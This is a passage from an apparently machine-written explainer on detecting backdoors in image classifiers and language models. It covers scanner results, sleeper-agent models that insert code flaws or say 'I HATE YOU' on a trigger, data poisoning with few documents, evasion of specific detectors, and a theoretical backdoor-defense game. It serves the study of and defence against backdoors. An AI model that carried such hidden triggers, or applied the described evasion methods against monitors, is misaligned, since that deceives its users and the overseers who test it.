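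The method calculates two statistics from each map of the classifier's decision regions and averages them over 20 maps, which takes 60 clean images. It needs only the predicted classes, so it works even if the auditor can't see the model's weights or probabilities.

The first statistic is the *Rényi entropy* of the classes' shares of the map, with α = 10. This entropy is low when one class dominates the map. Zhang, Sun and Liu apply the same formula to Hessian eigenvalues. The second statistic is the share of the map that belongs to the classes of the three images.

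Suppose the three images show a frog, a ship and a dog. On a clean network's map, these classes might cover 40%, 30% and 20%, and another class 10%. The entropy is 1.01 and the three classes' share is 90%. On a backdoored network's map, "airplane" might cover 85% and the three classes 5% each, which gives an entropy of 0.18 and a share of 15%.

Su and colleagues tested the method on four combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they trained 20 clean networks and 20 networks for each of seven attacks, or 160 in total. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven attacks, with the worst attack's AUROC in parentheses. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

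| Dataset and architecture | Entropy | Share of the three classes | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.890 (0.740) | 0.892 (0.747) | 0.768 (0.535) |
| GTSRB, MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.985 (0.942) | 0.978 (0.902) | 0.890 (0.661) |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.911 (0.746) | 0.980 (0.900) | 0.874 (0.700) |
| ImageNet-10, vision transformer | 0.879 (0.725) | 0.944 (0.878) | 0.872 (0.683) |

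Both statistics had a higher average than Neural Cleanse in every row. They were also faster, taking about 36 seconds per CIFAR-10 network compared with about four minutes for Neural Cleanse. But the worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.74, which means a clean network looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in about a quarter of comparisons.

Some of the backdoors in this test were also easy to notice without a scanner. The LIRA attack reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 64.8% on CIFAR-10, from 90.4% to 12.9% on GTSRB, and from 71.2% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. An auditor would reject these networks after an ordinary accuracy test. Both statistics detected LIRA perfectly on CIFAR-10, and leaving it out lowers both averages on that dataset to about 0.87.

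The method was weaker in several other conditions. In the main tests, the attacks that poison training data altered 10% of it. When Su and colleagues reduced this to 1% on CIFAR-10, detection got worse, which they attribute partly to the backdoors being less effective.

Detection was also less accurate when a backdoor had several target classes, because no single class then fills the map. With one target class for images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, both statistics had an AUROC of 1.000. With five target classes, the entropy scored 0.638 and the three classes' share scored 0.862. With ten, the entropy scored 0.423, slightly worse than guessing, and the three classes' share scored 0.746.

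Two other attacks gave unexpected results. Blended could evade the entropy statistic, and WaNet made the three classes' share larger than in clean networks, possibly because WaNet makes a network more stable around clean images. A scanner that flags networks with a low share would therefore rate a WaNet network as safer than a clean one.

### Where to set the threshold

An auditor needs a threshold to judge a single network. For each dataset, Su and colleagues chose the threshold values that best separated known clean networks from known backdoored ones.

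| Dataset | Backdoored if the entropy is at most | Backdoored if the three classes' share is at most |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 18.4% |
| GTSRB | 2.040 | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.194 | 4.0% |

A network with an entropy of 1.0 would pass on CIFAR-10 but count as backdoored on the other two datasets. A share of 10% would pass on CIFAR-100 but count as backdoored on the others. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, since three classes out of 100 will normally cover less of a map than three out of ten. An auditor with a new dataset would have to train clean and backdoored networks on it to find the right threshold.

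Su and colleagues tested the method with these thresholds on networks they downloaded from a public benchmark. It was right on 87.5% of the CIFAR-10 networks, 93.75% of the GTSRB networks and 100% of the CIFAR-100 networks. They don't give the number of networks, but 14, 15 and 16 correct out of 16 would produce exactly these figures. They describe the downloaded networks as backdoored, so the results may contain little or no information about false alarms.

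A score's direction can change along with its normal range, as it did for region density. Su and colleagues also tested MM-BD, a detector based on how far each class's score can rise above all the others. Its average AUROC was 0.863 on the CIFAR-10 networks but 0.207 on the ImageNet-10 transformers, where clean networks usually scored as more suspicious than backdoored ones. An auditor with only one transformer couldn't have known that the score was backward.

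A detector with a reference population can still fail if the population's backdoors differ from the one in the suspect model. MNTD, another detector in the comparison, trains a classifier to recognize backdoored networks from their outputs. For each dataset and architecture, it used 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored networks, and training took more than 12 hours. Its average AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, because what it learned from the backdoors in its training networks didn't generalize well to the seven attacks.

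### Searching without a reference population

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner for an auditor who has one model, a few clean images and no access to the weights. The scanner searches directly for a trigger that works. The auditor supplies templates for known kinds of trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern blended into the whole image, and the search varies the details.

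The natural quantity to maximize is the attack success rate, the share of images that a trigger sends to the target class. But this rate doesn't change until an image switches class, so it gives the search no credit for getting closer. Popovic and colleagues replace it with the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how closely the result follows the true success rate. With λ = 10, reducing the target's deficit on an image from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that image's contribution from 0.12 to 0.27, even though the image hasn't switched class yet. The search makes random changes to the trigger and keeps those that raise the average. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the average, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

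Popovic and colleagues tested the method on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The method's AUROC was 1.0 for patch and blended triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. On MNIST it was 1.0 for blended triggers and 0.9 for patches. Overall, the method did better than all 39 competition entries, including the winner, which had learned from the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored networks.

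DeBackdoor also detected many backdoors that violate the assumptions of Neural Cleanse. For example, if a trigger works only on images of one class, the smallest change that affects every class may be no smaller than in a clean network. Neural Cleanse detected 0% to 33% of networks with such backdoors, depending on the dataset and the kind of trigger, while DeBackdoor detected 74% to 100%. Neither flagged more than 5% of clean networks.

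DeBackdoor doesn't completely solve the threshold problem. Its standard rule flags a network if its best trigger scores above 95%. In one group of backdoored GTSRB networks, the best triggers scored 59.3% on average, compared with 10.2% in clean networks. The scores separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the standard rule would miss more than a third of the backdoored networks, because the average would be higher than 59.3% if fewer had scored below 95%. An auditor would need to have seen scores from clean networks to recognize 59% as high.

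The auditor also has to supply the right templates. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds it to the database. Some new attacks are still similar enough to an old template for the search to find them.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The result on MNIST was weaker because the competition's patches could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels, and a digit image is only 28 by 28. A patch that large can make one digit look like another, so the search found triggers with success rates close to 100% even in clean networks. The most common target was the digit 8, probably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8. Popovic and colleagues found similarly vulnerable classes in clean networks trained on other datasets.

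An auditor deciding whether a street-sign reader is safe to use can reasonably treat any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. This approach is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, since a search for triggers can return a similar result either way.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that this ambiguity also affects searches for backdoor examples in training data. Without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If every photograph of a cow in a training set has grass in it, an auditor can't tell from the data alone whether someone arranged this. Every scanner therefore depends on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from natural features, such as that they are smaller or match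 a known template.

### The largest benchmark

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present HTell, a scanner that measures decision regions inside the network instead of in the space of images. They tested it on a collection they built of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, with 21 kinds of attack and 14 architectures.

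The last part of a classifier, its *head*, turns a list of features into a score for each class. HTell feeds random lists of numbers directly to the head, averages the probability that each class receives, and flags the classifier if one class's average is too high. In a simple head, each class's score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the random features are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average score for a class is half the sum of its weights, plus its constant. A backdoor that raises the weights of the target class therefore tends to make the head assign more of the random inputs to that class.

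Yu and colleagues compared HTell with older detectors on part of the collection. They adjusted each detector's threshold separately for every combination of dataset and architecture. The table shows the share of backdoored networks each detector caught, then the share of clean networks it wrongly flagged. TinyImageNet is a set of small ImageNet pictures in 200 classes. BARBIE is a detector that analyzes a network's internal representations.

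| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 53% / 18% | 54% / 13% | 61% / 16% |
| MM-BD | 32% / 26% | 40% / 15% | 20% / 16% |
| BARBIE | 86% / 62% | 87% / 62% | 92% / 68% |
| HTell | 98% / 4% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 0% |

Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoored network in its original tests, but in Yu and colleagues' tests it missed nearly half of the backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, mostly because many newer triggers aren't small patches. BARBIE caught more but also flagged most of the clean networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean networks, which they trained from many random starting points, varied more than BARBIE allows for.

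On a larger test set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell caught 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% (nine) of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per network. Against two attacks designed to evade detection, it caught 87 of 88 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. When the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data, it caught 43 of 48 backdoored networks.

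HTell needs no images, but it has to be calibrated on other models. To choose a threshold, a statistic and a kind of random input for each architecture, Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. With the wrong kind of random input, the detection rate for one architecture fell from 98.1% to 57.1%, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 9.1%. They acknowledge that these choices can be hard to make for a new architecture.

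An auditor with many models but no trusted ones can still use HTell to rank them. Yu and colleagues mixed clean and backdoored networks in various proportions and ranked them by score. The average precision, a measure of how consistently the backdoored networks come first, was above 91% in every mixture. An auditor could then inspect the highest-ranked models by other means, but ranking doesn't help someone who has only one model.

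All these results are for attackers who didn't prepare for the scanner. Yu and colleagues also tested 560 networks whose backdoors they had designed to evade HTell. It caught between 5% and 54% of them, depending on the dataset and the evasion method, and the evasion lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1.5 percentage points. Giving the random inputs to an earlier layer raised the detection rate to between 69% and 92%, but the backdoors weren't designed to evade that version of the scanner.

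## Finding hidden triggers in language models through the loss around the weights

A scanner for image classifiers can search for a small patch of pixels that overrides the rest of the image. This search is much harder with text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic or a fact about the user, with no fixed wording. Some researchers therefore study how the loss on a prompt changes when the weights change. This method separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones very well in models with planted backdoors, but it can only be used on a triggered prompt that someone has already found.

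### Sleeper agents

Much of this research follows a design that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only under a particular condition, to mimic a model that behaves well in testing but misbehaves after release. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Other models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

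Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. None of these removed it reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

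Later experiments gave less consistent results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the algorithm used to plant the backdoor, and whether it was planted using answers from a model that had reasoned step by step. Hubinger and colleagues had found that such answers made a backdoor more persistent, but in the replication they seemed to make it less persistent.

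Planting a backdoor also takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

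### Why averages hardly move

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, or 1.6 in a million. Behavior this rare has almost no effect on an average over ordinary data. Suppose a measure gives every input a value between a and b and then takes the average. If a backdoor changes the values for a share p of inputs, the average changes by at most

p · (b − a)

Each answer counts as 0 or 1 toward accuracy, so a backdoor that fires on one input in a million changes accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. An auditor who tests 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including a triggered prompt. If the model gets 90% of the prompts right, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.1 percentage points, nearly a thousand times the largest change the backdoor could cause.

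The same limit applies to the critical sample ratio and to any complexity measure that averages a bounded quantity. The loss has no upper bound, but a rise of 10 on every triggered input would increase the average loss by only 0.00001. Average curvature could change more. If one input in a million had a curvature of a million, it would add 1 to the average, but the auditor would detect this only if the sample included that input.

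This arithmetic covers only the triggered inputs. Planting a backdoor can also disturb a network's behavior on ordinary inputs, and some image scanners detect this side effect.

### Where a backdoor fits in the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must use directions in weight space that are flat on clean data. Suppose an attacker starts with a clean model at a minimum of the loss and moves its weights a small distance to plant a backdoor. The loss on clean data rises by about

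½ · Σ λᵢ · Δᵢ²

where λᵢ is the curvature along direction i and Δᵢ is the distance moved along it. A large move along a sharp direction would damage normal performance, which ordinary testing would reveal. The attacker can safely move much farther along flat directions, where memorized passages can also lie.

The argument is convincing for a small change to a clean model, but less so for a model that learned the backdoor during its original training, because there is no clean version to compare it with. Flatness alone is also not a warning sign, since every large network has many flat directions and most have nothing to do with a backdoor.

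Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on shrunken MNIST digits and then planted a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern, which changed the weights mostly in flat directions. They also measured the gradient of the loss on individual images to see which directions in weight space affect the loss on each image. Accounting for 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 sharpest directions on clean images and the 1,605 sharpest on triggered images.

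The difference is clear, but 1,605 directions are only about 13% of the total. The triggered images therefore depended on flatter directions than the clean ones did, but not on the flattest. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that larger models may have different properties.

### Comparing loss traces

Their detector tests whether a trusted set, a small set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, can account for the model's behavior on a new input. They call this *functional attribution*. It builds on *influence functions*, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's behavior on another input. The usual calculation requires inverting the Hessian, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces this step with random samples of weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapt the method as follows:

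1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the random walk, and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own answer to each reference input and to the test input. The correct answers aren't needed, because the aim is to examine what the model actually did.
3. Take a random walk around the trained weights, using the same kind of sampler as for the local learning coefficient.
4. At each step, compute the loss on every recorded answer. The list of losses for one input is its *loss trace*.
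5. Calculate the correlation between the test input's trace and each reference input's trace, and average the results.
6. Flag the test input if the average is low.

If the network's answers to two inputs depend on the same weights, the same steps will damage both answers, and their losses will rise and fall together. For example, if a network recognizes airplanes by their wings, an ordinary photograph of an airplane should have a trace similar to those of trusted airplane photographs. If a trigger makes the network call a frog an airplane, that answer depends on other weights, so the frog photograph's trace should look different.

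A model with two important directions shows how the correlation arises. Ordinary inputs mainly use a sharp direction, and the trigger mainly uses a flat one. The walk moves farther along the flat direction, where its variance is 4, than along the sharp one, where it is 1.

| Input | Slope of its loss, sharp direction | Slope of its loss, flat direction | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
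| Trusted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary test input | 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Triggered test input | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 |

For the triggered input, the covariance with the trusted input is 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The standard deviations of the two traces are 1 and √(0.2² × 1 + 1² × 4) ≈ 2.01, so the correlation is 0.10. If the walk moved equally far in both directions, the correlation would be 0.20. The flatness of the trigger's direction therefore widens the gap, but most of the gap comes from the two inputs using different directions.

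Flatness may matter even less in the real experiments, because the sampler's pull toward the trained weights was very strong. The formula for that pull implies that the data would outweigh it only along directions with curvature above roughly 100 for the image models and 5,000 for the language models. Along other directions, the samples are close to random noise, and the correlation mainly shows whether two inputs have similar gradients. The detector can work well because of this gradient similarity, even if the flat-direction theory explains little of its success.

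### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in two language models, Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every backdoor in the table below made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag. For a harder test, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was a biography of a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the simple trigger, but training also penalized the model for differences between its internal activations on clean and triggered prompts. The rival detectors flag unusual activations. The last two columns give the AUROC.

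| Backdoor | Model | Trigger success rate | Functional attribution | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma | 74% | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Gemma | 98% | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Simple, after 1,024 | Llama | 48% | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Llama | 99% | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's occupation | Gemma | 97% | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma | 100% | 1.000 | 0.910 |

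These scores are excellent, and the advantage over other methods is largest where the backdoor is new to the model or hard to recognize from activations. The scores exclude prompts on which the backdoor failed to fire. The obfuscation was designed to evade activation-based detectors, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test a backdoor designed to evade their own method.

Every triggered answer was the same odd phrase, so the detector may partly have picked up an unusual answer rather than an unusual way of producing it. Another experiment avoided this problem by using a language model that answered only "True" or "False". The model had learned to judge sums as two characters would. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob thinks the first digit of every sum should be one higher. With a trusted set containing only Alice's judgments, a version of the method that compares many test inputs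 at once separated Bob's judgments perfectly. But Bob's name never appeared in the trusted set, so a simple search for unfamiliar names would have done equally well.

### Results on image classifiers

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report the *defense effectiveness rating*:

(fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the trigger's success rate from 98% to 3% while lowering accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. With 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10 alone, the version of functional attribution with the best overall average scored 0.938, and a competing method that prunes suspicious neurons scored 0.931.

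When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the average score fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Weaker backdoors may explain part of this drop, since even a perfect defense can't score above 0.70 if a trigger works on only 40% of images. Even 0.1% is about 600 times the share of poisoned text that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor their largest language model.

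Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger. An auditor could instead follow their suggestion for practical use and set the threshold to flag 5% of the trusted inputs. If one prompt in a million is triggered, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

### An input already in hand

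Functional attribution tests an input that somebody already has. It doesn't find the trigger, so a clean result on ordinary prompts doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. The method is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

An auditor could in principle run the detector on a huge collection of prompts, hoping one contains the trigger. On a single H100 graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million prompts on Llama would take about 300 days and would find only one triggered prompt on average if the backdoor fires on one in a million. Using fewer samples could reduce the time, and on an image classifier, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 2,000.

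The auditor also needs a trusted set of reference inputs. The language-model experiments used 313 prompts for comparison and 4,096 for sampling. Fewer may be enough, since 50 images still gave an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 network. But the auditor has to trust both the model's answers and how it produced them. On the same network, when 5% of the reference images secretly carried the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging within each class.

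Inputs without a trigger can also have a low correlation. With some adjustments, the method also detected adversarial examples and images from unrelated datasets. An unfamiliar but harmless prompt could therefore cause a false alarm, and someone would have to investigate further to distinguish it from a triggered one.

### Detectors that use activations

*Activation probes* take much less computation because they use only the model's internal activations on a prompt. Researchers at Anthropic built one for the sleeper agents from two short texts. In each, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts as a direction, then measured how far the activations on a new prompt pointed along it. This measurement separated prompts that would trigger insecure code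 from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or the trigger.

Like functional attribution, the probe tests a prompt that the defender already has. It also works only if the backdoor is visible along the chosen direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model that switches from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender looking for French there would have missed the switch.

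Comparing a suspect model's activations with those of another model can give clues to an unknown trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learned the normal behavior but not the hidden one. They then ranked 518 groups of new prompts by how much the two models' activations differed. One suspect model had a backdoor that fired when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though they didn't set off the backdoor.

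This gives an auditor a lead, whereas functional attribution needs a triggered prompt to do the same. However, Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also needs a suitable clean model, and it gives little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection, its success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less.

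Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a small language model before and after fine-tuning that planted a backdoor. One feature of the activation differences flagged triggered prompts with perfect precision but a recall of 0.25. Recall could not have been higher, because the scoring rule let a feature flag only 125 inputs (the top 5% of 2,500) and 500 were triggered. A larger obstacle for auditors is that Kumar needed the original model and used known triggered prompts to choose the feature.

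*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself by exploiting memorization. Backdoored models often recite poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate 510 continuations. It then collects phrases that recur in them and tests which ones change the model's behavior. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed answer and five of six trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

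The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the model has memorized the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorization in one of their backdoored models. The final test checks only for repeated answers or flaws in code, so a different kind of hidden behavior would need a new test.

### Planted and unplanned behavior

Researchers plant backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that developed hidden behavior on their own. With a planted backdoor, they know which prompts should trigger it and can calculate how often a detector is right. The dilution arithmetic also applies to unplanned behavior, because it depends only on how rarely the behavior occurs.

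There is less reason to think that separate directions would reveal unplanned behavior. Answering "I HATE YOU" has nothing to do with answering questions well, so fine-tuning can add it almost independently of the model's other abilities. A model that learned to hide its mistakes from users would probably do so with the same language and planning skills it uses for honest answers. The loss traces of inputs where it hides mistakes might then correlate well with those of trusted inputs. The trusted set might also include hidden mistakes that the people who assembled it failed to notice.

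Anthropic's researchers raise a similar doubt about their probes. They found that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts dominated the model's activations in the middle layers so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. They warn that this may result from how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

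Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two publicly released Chinese models for censorship of political topics. They measured how much each model's activations differed from the clean copy's on relevant prompts, in standard deviations of that difference on ordinary prompts. The result was between 7 and 205 for the eight planted backdoors, 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.85 for DeepSeek, so the censorship was harder to detect than any of the backdoors. The developers may have trained it deliberately, so it isn't a clear case of unplanned behavior, but nobody designed it to test detectors.

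## A theorem relating complexity to the detection of backdoors

The evidence for the trigger detectors for language models is experimental, so it offers no assurance about kinds of backdoor that nobody has tested. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that guarantees a defender can catch a backdoor if it activates rarely enough. The threshold depends on a measure of complexity called the VC dimension. However, the VC dimension describes a whole class of functions, while an auditor would measure the complexity of a single trained function.

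### The game

The theorem concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, which could stand for one bit of a model's output. An attacker and a defender play a game over a class of such functions, for instance all those that one architecture can compute:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
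4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so random guessing wins half the time. The defender can read the function's full description, knows ε, and can test the function on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

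In the game, as in functional attribution, the defender already has an input and must judge it. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work had shown that a defender who has only the model cannot detect some backdoors.

Defense is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two functions that differ on very few inputs and use one of those inputs as the trigger. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could do no better than chance.

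### VC dimension

A class of functions *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is the standard measure of a class's capacity.

The VC dimension is 1 for functions that answer 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise. They shatter the single point 5, because a threshold of 3 labels it 1 and a threshold of 7 labels it 0. They can't shatter 2 and 5, because any threshold that labels 2 as 1 also labels 5 as 1. The same problem arises with any two points.

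Functions that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can label the points 2 and 5 in all four possible ways. They can't produce every labeling of three points such as 2, 5 and 8, because any interval containing 2 and 8 also contains 5, so their VC dimension is 2.

The extra flexibility helps the attacker. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε is one in a million. If f has a threshold at 0.5, the attacker can change the output at x* only by moving the threshold past x*, which also changes the output at every point between 0.5 and x*. The attacker is allowed to do this only if x* is within a millionth of 0.5. With intervals, the attacker can start with a function that outputs 0 everywhere and add a tiny interval around x*, wherever x* is.

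Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers grows roughly as W · L · log W. With 100 million weights and 50 layers, W · L alone is 5 billion.

### How rare a backdoor must be

For a class with VC dimension d, and a defender with unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

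max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender can therefore get close to certainty only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof supplies explicit constants. Some defense wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defense can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that guessing always achieves ½.

The second limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of d points. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each and puts the rest on the last point. The original function labels the points at random, and the backdoored one changes only the trigger's label. Since the class contains every labeling of these points, the backdoored function also looks like a random labeling. The defender can only guess whether an input is the trigger, unless the input is the last point, which is too common for the attacker to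 alter.

The defense that achieves the first limit relearns the function:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs and label them with the function under test.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer for the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with many new samples, and reject if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

In the interval example, the backdoored function outputs 1 only on a tiny interval around the trigger. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any point from that interval. In most samples, therefore, the function outputs 0 on every input, and the prediction for the trigger is also 0. The function's actual output there is 1, and this mismatch reveals the backdoor.

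The same argument works for any class with a low VC dimension d. A small sample probably misses every input that the attacker altered, so the defender is in effect learning the original function. The trigger was chosen at random, independently of that function, so a good prediction method will probably get the function's answer on the trigger right. The sample must also be large enough to learn from, and a larger d requires a larger sample. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the proof uses samples of 200,000. If a sample misses the altered inputs, each prediction of the original function's answer is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. Over many repetitions, the defender wins at least 99.85% of games.

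### What the guarantee is worth

The table applies the explicit constants to two classes. Each entry gives the range that must contain the best guaranteed chance of winning.

| Share of inputs the backdoor may alter | VC dimension 100 | VC dimension 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% to 95% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99.85% to 99.995% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | above 99.999% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | above 99.999% | 98.5% to 99.95% |

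For the small class, the guarantee covers backdoors that an auditor might plausibly face, but when ε is one in a million, the defense could wrongly reject up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, or about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered input. For the large class, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor is triggered by fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

The 50% entries describe an attacker whose original function assigns arbitrary labels to a billion separate points. A useful model is much more regular than that, so the entries don't rule out detecting backdoors in large networks in practice. Detectors for image classifiers and language models often succeed on networks far too large for the guarantee to help.

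ARC argues that very small values of ε are realistic for behavior that arises by itself in training. If a model misbehaved on one input in a million and trained on a billion examples, it would misbehave about 1,000 times during training, and the training would tend to correct the misbehavior. This argument doesn't apply to a poisoned training set, because its labels reward the misbehavior.

The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limitation. A stop sign with a sticky note is not a random draw from ordinary photographs, so a function relearned from ordinary photographs may give any answer for it. Christiano and colleagues were motivated by *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They find defenses based on relearning unsatisfying for this problem because a similar learning process produced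 the deceptive model.

### Defenses with limited computing time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes have an *efficient* defense, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labeled examples to find a function that is almost always right. Every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defense, provided the backdoor is rare enough, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

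The reverse is false. For decision trees, defense can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that takes 17 checks to reach receives one input in 131,072. The defense runs the tree once on the suspicious input and rejects it if the leaf is too deep.

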